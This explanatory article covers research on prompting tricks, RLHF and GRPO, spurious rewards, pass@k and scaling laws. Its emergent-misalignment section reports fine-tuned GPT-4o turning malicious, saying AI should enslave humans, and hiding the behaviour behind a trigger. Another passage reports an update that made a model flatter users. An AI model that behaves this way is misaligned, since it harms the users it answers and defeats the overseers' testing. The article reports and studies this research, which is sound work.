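The evidence for tricks based on tone is weaker. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, the first of the Prompting Science Reports from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. They asked each question 100 times with each prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". On some questions, the choice between these two changed GPT-4o's accuracy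 by up to 60 percentage points, but the polite prompt did better on some and the commanding prompt on others, so the differences cancelled out over the whole set.

The 60-point figure comes from the most extreme questions, so it exaggerates the usual effect. It does show how somebody who tests politeness on a few questions could conclude that it helps or that it does harm. Most published tests run each question only once, so they miss how much a model's answers to the same question vary. When Meincke and colleagues counted a question as solved only if the model got it right all 100 times, most prompts did hardly better than guessing.

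The fourth Wharton report covers expert roles, such as telling a model to act as a physics expert. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* describes tests of six models on about 500 difficult questions. Expert roles did not consistently improve accuracy, even when the role matched the subject, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all encouraged users to assign roles. Telling a model to answer as a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six models. Roles can still help change the style of an answer.

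An apparent advantage for rude prompts nearly disappeared when the test was repeated. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) found that GPT-4o got 84.8% of 50 questions right with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones, a difference of two questions. When they repeated the test in February 2026, the scores were 82.6% and 82.2%.

Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, then tested four models on 570 questions covering 57 subjects, and added threats such as "I will destroy you". The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ten runs:

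| Model | Neutral | Very polite | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 80.3 | 78.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 72.6 | 67.0 | 64.2 |

Threats lowered three models' scores, one by 11 points, and slightly raised the fourth's. Flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score by 10 points and barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone steers models into different modes of reasoning, but their experiments measured only the answers, so they could not test this. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) reports that very rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, which is further evidence against rudeness as a general trick.

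### Which tricks lasted?

*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of three developers. Each model wrote Python functions for 195 tasks, three times with each prompt. The table shows the average percentage change in the number of tasks solved, compared with a plain prompt. The prompts in the last column asked for step-by-step reasoning and included examples of right and wrong explanations.

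| Model | "Step by step" | Two examples | Right and wrong explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −1.2 | +10.2 | +8.2 |
| GPT-4o | −2.0 | +2.8 | +9.3 |
| Mistral-7B | +10.0 | +11.0 | +6.6 |
| Mistral-Large | −3.8 | +11.8 | +12.2 |
| Qwen2 | −3.2 | −5.5 | −5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.3 | +2.4 | +6.4 |

The request to think step by step helped only Mistral-7B. Some changes are too small to mean much, since GPT-4o never lost more than three tasks in a run. Mistral-Large is also far larger than Mistral-7B, so the two differ in more than age. Examples lasted better and helped all three newer models, although two plain examples helped GPT-4o much less than GPT-3.5-Turbo.

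Rudyk and colleagues think newer models have learned some of what the prompts used to supply. They cite an evaluation in which models trained to reason before answering often did as well or better with plain instructions. Yang and colleagues' 2023 results were early, slight evidence of this. "Let's think step by step" raised PaLM 2-L's score by 38 points but raised the score of text-bison, which had been trained to follow instructions, by only 8.

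The phrase has therefore lost much of its value, but developers now use the method behind it when training models to reason. The depth theory helps explain why both could happen. If the benefit comes from the written steps, a phrase that prompts them should stop helping once a model writes them without it. Solved examples also have a partial explanation, and they can still give a new model information that its training didn't, such as the format the user wants.

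Nobody has a tested explanation for why one automatically found phrase beats another, or why a threat helps one model and harms another. These were also the effects that varied most from model to model. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* warns more generally that a prompt that works well with one version of a model may fail with the next.

If tricks that have been explained last longer, the size of their effects may be the reason. Having GPT-3 write out its reasoning raised its MultiArith score by 61 points, whereas rude prompts initially seemed to be worth 4 points. Large effects are more likely to survive a second test, and they give researchers more reason to look for an explanation.

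Repeating the tests was enough to expose the weak tricks. Kojima and colleagues had also tried "Let's think step by step" on a second model, Google's PaLM, where it raised the GSM8K score from 12.5% to 43.0%. A rule requiring such a repeat would have allowed that phrase in 2022 and rejected rude prompts. A rule requiring the mechanism to be understood first would have rejected both, because the theory of why written steps help came at least a year later and still explains only part of the gain.

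## What does reinforcement learning change in a model?

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, so it can affect everything the model writes afterwards, whereas a prompt affects only one conversation. Developers know exactly which answers the training rewards, but much less about what the model learns from those rewards. In 2025, researchers found that one popular model got much better at a maths test even when they gave out the rewards at random.

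### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version of RLHF that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers that the model gave to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one.

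OpenAI used these pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. Its loss for one pair is:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that a person would choose the first answer. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the predicted probability of that choice is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Adding 5 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, because both depend only on the difference.

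In the last step, OpenAI trained the language model on these scores with a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO. The reward model only approximates what people prefer, so a language model that chases its scores too hard can end up with answers that score well and are bad. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

objective = average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))]

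Here π(y|x) is the probability the model now assigns to answer y after prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability the starting model assigned to it. The penalty for an answer that has become ten times more likely is 2.3β. A larger β keeps the model closer to the starting model.

This objective has an exact best solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), and dividing by Z(x) makes the results add up to 1. Solving this formula for r and substituting the result into the objective shows why this solution is best. The objective becomes β log Z(x), which training cannot change, minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much π differs from π*. The divergence is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when they match.

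Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with starting probabilities of 10% and 90%, and the first has a reward 2 points higher. If β is 0.5, the first answer's weight relative to the second is multiplied by exp(2/0.5), or about 54.6. The weights become 5.46 and 0.9, so the first answer's probability rises to about 86%. If β were 2, it would rise only to about 23%. Any two answers with equal rewards keep the same relative proportions.

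The formula describes the target of training, not what the network learns. Computing Z(x) would require scoring every possible answer, so training samples some answers, adjusts the weights a little and repeats this for a limited number of steps. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that improves one answer also changes answers to other prompts. As in pretraining, many different internal computations could reach the same target. The main version of InstructGPT had a slightly different target, because OpenAI added a term that rewarded the model for predicting text from pretraining.

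### The result that led to adoption

InstructGPT's gains were large. Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. They preferred the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had carefully chosen examples in its prompt. On tasks that required the model to use only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

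Ouyang and colleagues also compared the stages, which works as a rough ablation. GPT-3 did worst, a good prompt helped, imitation training helped more, and reinforcement learning did best. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. The reward model correctly predicted about 72% of the first group's choices, roughly as often as those contractors agreed with one another.

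OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it in November 2022. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes RLHF as "key to training early AI assistants".

Comparing model sizes suggests that RLHF mostly changed how the model used what it had already learned. The small InstructGPT presumably knew much less than GPT-3, but it did what people asked. Nobody had explained the mechanism behind this change. InstructGPT could also answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although more than 96% of its training data was in English and little of it concerned code. Ouyang and colleagues thought it had generalised the idea of following instructions, but did not look inside the network to check.

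Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, until OpenAI mixed pretraining text back in. Rewarding approval can also teach a model to flatter users, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

### Rewards from a checking program

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning on checkable answers (RLVR) keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. The program usually rewards a correct answer with 1 and any other with 0. This removes the risk that a reward model misjudges an answer, though a model can still reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Developers often drop the drift penalty too.

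One popular algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one of four answers is right, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. The update makes tokens in the right answer more likely and tokens in the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers are wrong, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

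GRPO also clips its updates. In a typical set-up, it stops pushing a token's probability up once that probability reaches 1.2 times its old value. Clipping is meant to keep training stable, but it became central to the dispute over random rewards.

### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how good the rewards had to be. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that many researchers used for such experiments. They used the same maths problems each time and changed only the rule for giving rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems.

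| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance (a 50% probability for every answer) | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

To test rewards for wrong answers, Shao and colleagues kept only the problems on which the model's most common answer was incorrect, and rewarded it for giving that answer. Many of these answers were close to the right ones, so the training may still have encouraged mostly sound reasoning. The improvement from random rewards is harder to explain, because those rewards contain no information about the answer. Changing the probability of a reward from 50% to 70%, 30% or even 0.1% changed how fast the model improved but not the general result. The model did not change when it received no rewards.

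Shao and colleagues then repeated the experiment on eight other models. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every kind of reward except random ones, which had less consistent effects. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse when the rewards were random or wrong. The OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards.

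The results also depended on the test. On AIME 2025, a competition whose problems were newer than any of the models' training data, correct rewards clearly outperformed the others. The other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

The finding cast doubt on many papers that had proposed substitutes for correct rewards and tested them mainly on Qwen models. Shao and colleagues retested two of these methods, one of which trains on a single example, and found that they worked on Qwen but often failed on other model families. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning recommends that researchers include random or wrong rewards as a control.

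### Why did random rewards help?

Shao and colleagues looked for habits that the training might have strengthened. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, though it could not run the code and had to guess the output. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Training on random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to more than 95%.

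Shao and colleagues tested whether writing code explains the gains. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they rewarded responses with boxed answers only if the responses contained no Python, the gain from that reward disappeared. The gain from rewarding wrong answers survived the same restriction on MATH-500, though it shrank on harder tests. Writing code therefore explains only part of the gains.

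Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards favour code because of clipping. GRPO's advantages average out to zero when rewards are random, so the pushes up and down should cancel, but in their account, clipping upsets this balance. A token with a probability of 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach, while a token at 2% hits its limit at 2.4%. Clipping thus holds back rare tokens more than common ones, and the model falls back on what it already tends to do. When they switched clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the 2025 version of their paper, but by February 2026 they were offering clipping as the explanation.

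Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found almost the reverse in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs, the same Qwen model often improved with clipping switched off and sometimes got worse with it on. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that its contribution was at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the update. The calculation is not decisive, because a small but consistent effect can add up over hundreds of steps while larger random ones cancel. The experiments are better evidence against clipping as the explanation. But Shao and colleagues had also noticed that runs without clipping varied widely and sometimes did well by luck, so the two groups may disagree partly because each had only a few runs.

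A simpler possibility is that the model had seen the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. It also answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. On LiveMathBench, a test released later, neither model completed any of the problems. Qwen's training text evidently contained many of the MATH-500 problems, some perhaps with solutions.

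Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards led to steady improvement, random rewards gave small and unstable gains at best, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined performance. This supports the idea that random rewards mainly help Qwen retrieve remembered answers. The comparison is imperfect because the new problems were long sums instead of varied maths questions. They also needed a graded reward for near misses, since the model almost never got every decimal right.

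Part of the apparent gain came from a baseline prompt that lowered the models' scores, rather than from learning maths. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored far lower with the official chat format than with the problem alone. Much of the improvement from training only restored the scores the model could already reach without the format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a note by the team behind the random-reward experiments, reports that a prompt of irrelevant placeholder text, without any training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards did.

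Chen and colleagues doubt that memorisation explains everything. They got gains from random rewards in a Llama model that had learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, while a small Qwen model with probable exposure to the test gained little. They propose that strong models benefit more. If a model writes G answers to a problem and n of them are correct, replacing correct rewards with random ones costs on average

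n(G − n) / G

units of push towards the correct answers. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are.

This helps explain why noise does less damage to a strong model, but not why the model improves. On average, random rewards do not push a model towards correct answers, however strong it is. A strong model loses less only because correct rewards would have taught it less. The Llama result also does not rule out memorisation, since Chen and colleagues say that both the original Llama and its teacher showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

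*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the network and traces the gains to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. However, it assumes that questions the model got wrong before training and right afterwards had leaked from the test, though the model could have started getting some of them right for other reasons. A review from October 2026, *Checking the Checkers*, still called the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Memorisation is the explanation with the best direct evidence for Qwen on MATH-500. The code experiments show that a change of habit can also raise the score, but neither explanation accounts for the gains in every model.

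### Does the training add abilities?

If random rewards can bring out what a model already knows, correct rewards might do mostly the same. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

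pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time. Its average success rate on a single attempt is 26%, but it will almost certainly solve both at least once in 256 attempts, so its pass@256 is close to 100%. If training raises its success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero, the single-attempt average rises to 45%, but pass@256 falls to 50%.

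Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and problems with pictures. Trained models did better on one attempt, but base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Six different reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results.

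Lucky guesses do not seem to account for this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest school maths problems it could solve, and found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them. Programming answers had to pass a set of tests, which is almost impossible by guessing. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, although the researchers checked only two problems.

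Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not give it new kinds of reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger one, did expand the range of problems the model could solve. Their paper was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS in 2025.

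Memorised test questions complicate the result but are unlikely to explain it alone. A base model that has seen an answer may well produce it at least once in 256 attempts, and Yue and colleagues used MATH-500 and other tests that Wu and colleagues later found in Qwen's training data. But the result also appeared on Minerva, where Wu and colleagues found hardly any memorisation, and in a Llama model.

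Some evidence points the other way. Wu and colleagues found that training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the new arithmetic problems above the base model's best-of-16 score. However, 16 attempts is far fewer than the numbers at which Yue and colleagues saw base models pull ahead, and the Llama model that Wu and colleagues trained did not exceed its own best-of-16 score. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) cites other work in which pass@k rose substantially after training. It argues that RLVR can build new abilities by improving small steps the model can already do, until long chains of them become possible.

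Reinforcement learning could let a model solve problems that seemed beyond it by making it more reliable at steps it can already do. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so even a test with 1,024 attempts would probably not show that it can. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will solve the long problem 36% of the time.

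The dispute thus depends partly on what counts as an ability. A language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution with enough attempts. They therefore limit the number of attempts to what is practical. The 20-step problem would count as a new ability by that standard, but not by a stricter one that requires a kind of step the base model never takes.

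The target formula does not settle the matter either. With a drift penalty, an answer that starts out extremely rare needs a very large reward to become common. Without the penalty, which Yue and colleagues left out of their training runs, the ideal model would put all its probability on correct answers, however rare they were at first. In practice, GRPO can reward only the answers the model writes. If the model never finds a correct solution to a hard problem, it has to improve on easier ones first.

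It is also unclear how far these experiments apply to the leading models of 2026. Most used models with 7 to 32 billion weights and fairly short training, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would eventually take a model past the limits of its base model. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's reasoning models now carry out research projects, but this does not rule out such a limit. He also writes that better pretraining has made models much smarter even without written reasoning, so the models' achievements do not show how much reinforcement learning added.

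### When narrow training changes a model broadly

Post-training can also change behavior unrelated to the task it is meant to teach. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used imitation training, without reinforcement learning, to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant responding to coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. It sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

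When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code without becoming malicious elsewhere. Its behavior elsewhere evidently depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. In another experiment, they trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. The malicious answers appeared only with the trigger, so a test without it would have missed them.

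Betley and colleagues did not have a full explanation. A few months later, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found part of one in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first showed that using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad answers could have the same effect. They then compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad examples, and looked for features, which are patterns of activity that tend to go with a recognisable kind of text.

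One feature that stood out was most active on text in the voice of morally dubious characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the retrained model reduced them. These interventions show that the feature helps cause malicious answers rather than only correlating with them. The feature also helped predict which models would misbehave. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour.

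The likely explanation is that the model had already learned to imitate such characters from its pretraining text, and the bad examples strengthened this tendency. Similarly, random rewards strengthened Qwen's existing code habit. In both cases, training on one set of examples affected answers to many other prompts because all the answers share the same weights. The target formula would not predict this, because if training rewards only answers about code, the ideal model's answers to everything else stay unchanged.

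The toxic persona feature is a better explanation of how the bad behaviour spreads than of which training data will cause it. Pachocki expects that an AI agent trained to carry out malicious acts would probably go beyond what its operator intended. He wrote in September 2026 that "we do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization", and thought researchers were unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

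## What do scaling laws predict, and what do they leave out?

Developers can often predict a model's average error before they train it, though they have no theory that predicts what it will learn. They predict the error with a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates it to the model's size, the amount of training data and the computing power used in training. Developers can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so they experiment on small models and use the formula to choose the size of the large one.

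### Kaplan's law and Chinchilla

Jared Kaplan and colleagues made scaling laws widely known with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). One of their formulas was:

loss = (a/N)^p + (b/S)^q

N is the number of weights and S is roughly the number of training steps. The researchers fitted the other four values to their measurements. Each term is a power law, so doubling N or S cuts its term by a fixed percentage.

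Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use extra computing power mostly for larger models. They recommended that a developer with ten times the computing power make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers took a similar approach when they trained GPT-3 (175 billion weights), DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

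Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found instead that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion as computing power increases. They based this on more than 400 models trained at DeepMind. With ten times the computing power, the model should be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

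To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same computing power as Gopher, but a quarter of the weights and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher and the other large models on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

Chinchilla also had a newer optimiser and kept a more precise copy of its weights during training. In a trial on a model with 680 million weights, those changes alone clearly helped, so they may account for some of Chinchilla's lead. A smaller experiment gave a cleaner comparison because it used equal computing power and matched settings for both models. The model with 2.80 billion weights, about the size Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, beat the one with 4.74 billion, about the size Kaplan's law implied.

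Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams disagreed because they differed in how they ran their experiments and what they counted. Developers gradually lower the learning rate over a training run, and Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model. Partway through a run, the rate was still high, so the loss was worse than it would have been if the run had been planned to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues think this made training on less text look less effective than it is.

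*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes later studies that found other causes for the gap. One traced it to the computation used by the last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and the tuning of the optimiser for each model size. Another attributed much of it to Kaplan's team leaving out the embedding weights, which turn tokens into numbers, when counting a model's size. The 2025 paper also varied Hoffmann's analysis in several ways and found that the advice held up.

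### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues used this formula, in which D is the number of training tokens:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which would still miss sometimes because people can continue a sentence in many ways. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited training. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens:

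406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34 = 0.083

410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 0.163

loss = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Doubling the weights takes 21% off the second term and lowers the loss to 1.92. Doubling the text instead takes 18% off the third term, which is larger, and lowers the loss to 1.91. Doubling both lowers it to 1.89. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so doubling both requires four times the computing power.

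The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14.4%, and 1.89 to about 15.1%. By this formula, no model could reach a typical probability above 18.5%.

### Correcting the fit

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants were wrong. They did not have the original measurements, so they recovered 245 of them from a chart in Hoffmann's paper, reading each model's size and computing power from the position of its dot and the loss from its colour. They set aside five outliers and fitted the same formula to the rest:

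loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The precision of the results had made them suspicious, because Hoffmann and colleagues reported that one exponent lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would take about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. One of the lead researchers on the DeepMind paper then confirmed the cause. The team had averaged the errors of the fit instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too early.

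The paper also introduced error by rounding its fitted constants, including β, which it gave as 0.28 instead of 0.2849. With the unrounded constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.92 instead of 1.94, a difference almost as large as the effect of doubling the model's size.

The table compares the two formulas:

| Model | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.937 | 1.974 |
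| Twice the weights | 1.919 | 1.956 |
| Twice the tokens | 1.908 | 1.957 |
| Twice both | 1.890 | 1.940 |

With the published constants, adding text would help Chinchilla much more than adding weights, and the best ratio would be about 70 tokens per weight. The two help about equally when the constants are corrected, so Chinchilla's 20 tokens per weight was already close to the best ratio. DeepMind had chosen that ratio because two other analyses of the experiments supported it, so the mistake did no harm to Chinchilla. Repeated measurement protected the developers, who had no theory that could have exposed the error.

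The correction did more to weaken the interpretation of the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues took E to be the entropy of natural text, a basic property of language. The correction raised the estimate of E from 1.69 to 1.82, which cuts the estimated improvement still available to a model like Chinchilla from about 0.25 to 0.16.

### Why a good fit is not a mechanism

Much of the formula's three-part form is true by definition. A trained network's loss must equal the sum of three parts: the loss of an ideal predictor, the amount by which the best possible network of the same size falls short of that predictor, and the amount by which the trained network falls short of that best network. The formula also assumes that the second part depends only on size, that the third depends only on the amount of text, and that both follow power laws. Those assumptions could be wrong.

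Hoffmann and colleagues looked to theory for the exponents. Results for much simpler two-layer networks suggested an exponent of 0.5 for model size, and results about training methods suggested that the exponent for data could not exceed 0.5. The measured exponents were 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. If the exponent for size were 0.5, doubling a model's size would cut the part of the loss that depends on size by 29%, compared with 21% in the worked example.

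The same formula also describes models that work differently. A diffusion language model starts from masked or scrambled text and fills it in over several rounds, instead of writing one token after another. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports similar exponents for such models, although they need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as Hoffmann recommends, and a correspondingly smaller model. If two designs produce nearly the same curve, we cannot tell from the curve how either one works internally.

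A formula that closely fits existing training runs can still forecast others poorly. *Skaling* (2026) tested Hoffmann's formula on a collection of runs and found that it accounted for 99.5% of the variation in loss, but its error was about three times as large on runs far outside the fitted range as on runs inside it. A revised formula, which lets the effects of model size and data interact, nearly halved the error inside the range but hardly improved forecasts far outside it. When the researchers fitted both formulas to only part of the collection, the revised one did much better than Hoffmann's on runs far outside the range, so the ranking of the formulas depends on which runs a developer has.

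A scaling law predicts the effect of changing the number of parameters (N) or training tokens (D), which is part of what a mechanistic account should do. But it doesn't predict the effect of using a new optimiser, training on a different kind of text or removing some of the network's attention heads. For those, the developer has to train more models and fit the constants again.

### What could produce the power laws?

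Some researchers derive scaling laws from the fact that a few patterns in language are very common and a great many are rare. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, by Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023), treats a model's knowledge as a set of separate skills, which the model learns starting with those most often useful. Suppose the kth skill is useful with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α). A model with room for n skills then lacks only the rarer ones, and the loss from lacking them is proportional to 1/n^α. If each skill takes up the same number of weights, this loss follows a power law in model size.

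The theory also links the two exponents. If a model needs a certain number of examples to learn a skill, then D tokens are enough for about D^(1/(1+α)) skills, and the remaining loss is proportional to:

1/D^(α/(1+α))

With α at 0.34, the simplest version of this theory predicts a β of about 0.25. Hoffmann's published value of 0.28 was fairly close, but the corrected value is 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02, so the correction removed some apparent support for that version.

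In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) study how a network stores what it has learned. A network's width, or dimension, is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. In two dimensions, for example, two arrows can stand at right angles, but a third must overlap with at least one of them. With many features in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is about 1/m, so doubling the width roughly halves the interference.

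When superposition was weak in Liu and colleagues' small test model, only the most common features were free of interference, and the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. When superposition was strong, the model represented all the features with some overlap, and the loss was inversely proportional to the model's width for a wide range of feature frequencies. The researchers also found strong superposition in four families of open language models, whose losses matched the theory.

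Hoffmann's models allow a rough check of strong superposition. Of the six the paper describes in detail, the largest has 6.8 billion weights and the smallest has 73 million, but the largest is only 5.6 times as wide. Strong superposition predicts that the part of the loss due to size is 5.6 times smaller in the largest model, and the corrected formula gives a factor of 4.8. The two are close, but one match is weak evidence because other theories can produce similar exponents.

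The explanations predict different results when researchers change the network or the training text. If strong superposition is right, a wide network with few layers should have less of this error than a narrow, deep one with the same number of weights. The theory of separate skills gives no reason to expect that. It implies that the exponent should change with the mix of common and rare patterns in the training text, whereas under strong superposition the exponent should stay much the same.

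Hoffmann and colleagues compared web text with computer code and found nearly the same best balance between model size and data for both. But that balance depends on the ratio of α to β, so both exponents could still differ between text and code if they changed in proportion.

Neither theory has much to do with the optimiser. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the term for training steps reflects the curvature of the loss landscape. Training is slower in the shallower directions, so the error might halve every 10 steps in one direction, every 100 in another and every 1,000 in a third. With enough directions spread over such a range, the total error can follow a power law even though the error in each direction falls exponentially. If this is right, an optimiser such as Muon, which moves equally far in every direction, could change how the loss falls with training. This explanation is compatible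 with strong superposition, which mainly concerns the network's size.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Even a complete explanation of the loss would not explain what a model can do, which is what customers and safety teams care about. If the loss falls from 1.94 to 1.89, a developer cannot tell from that drop whether the model can now write working software or help someone plan an attack.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, drew attention to this gap. It defined an ability as emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. In one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and then the scores rose sharply. This was worrying for safety because a dangerous ability might appear in the same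 way.

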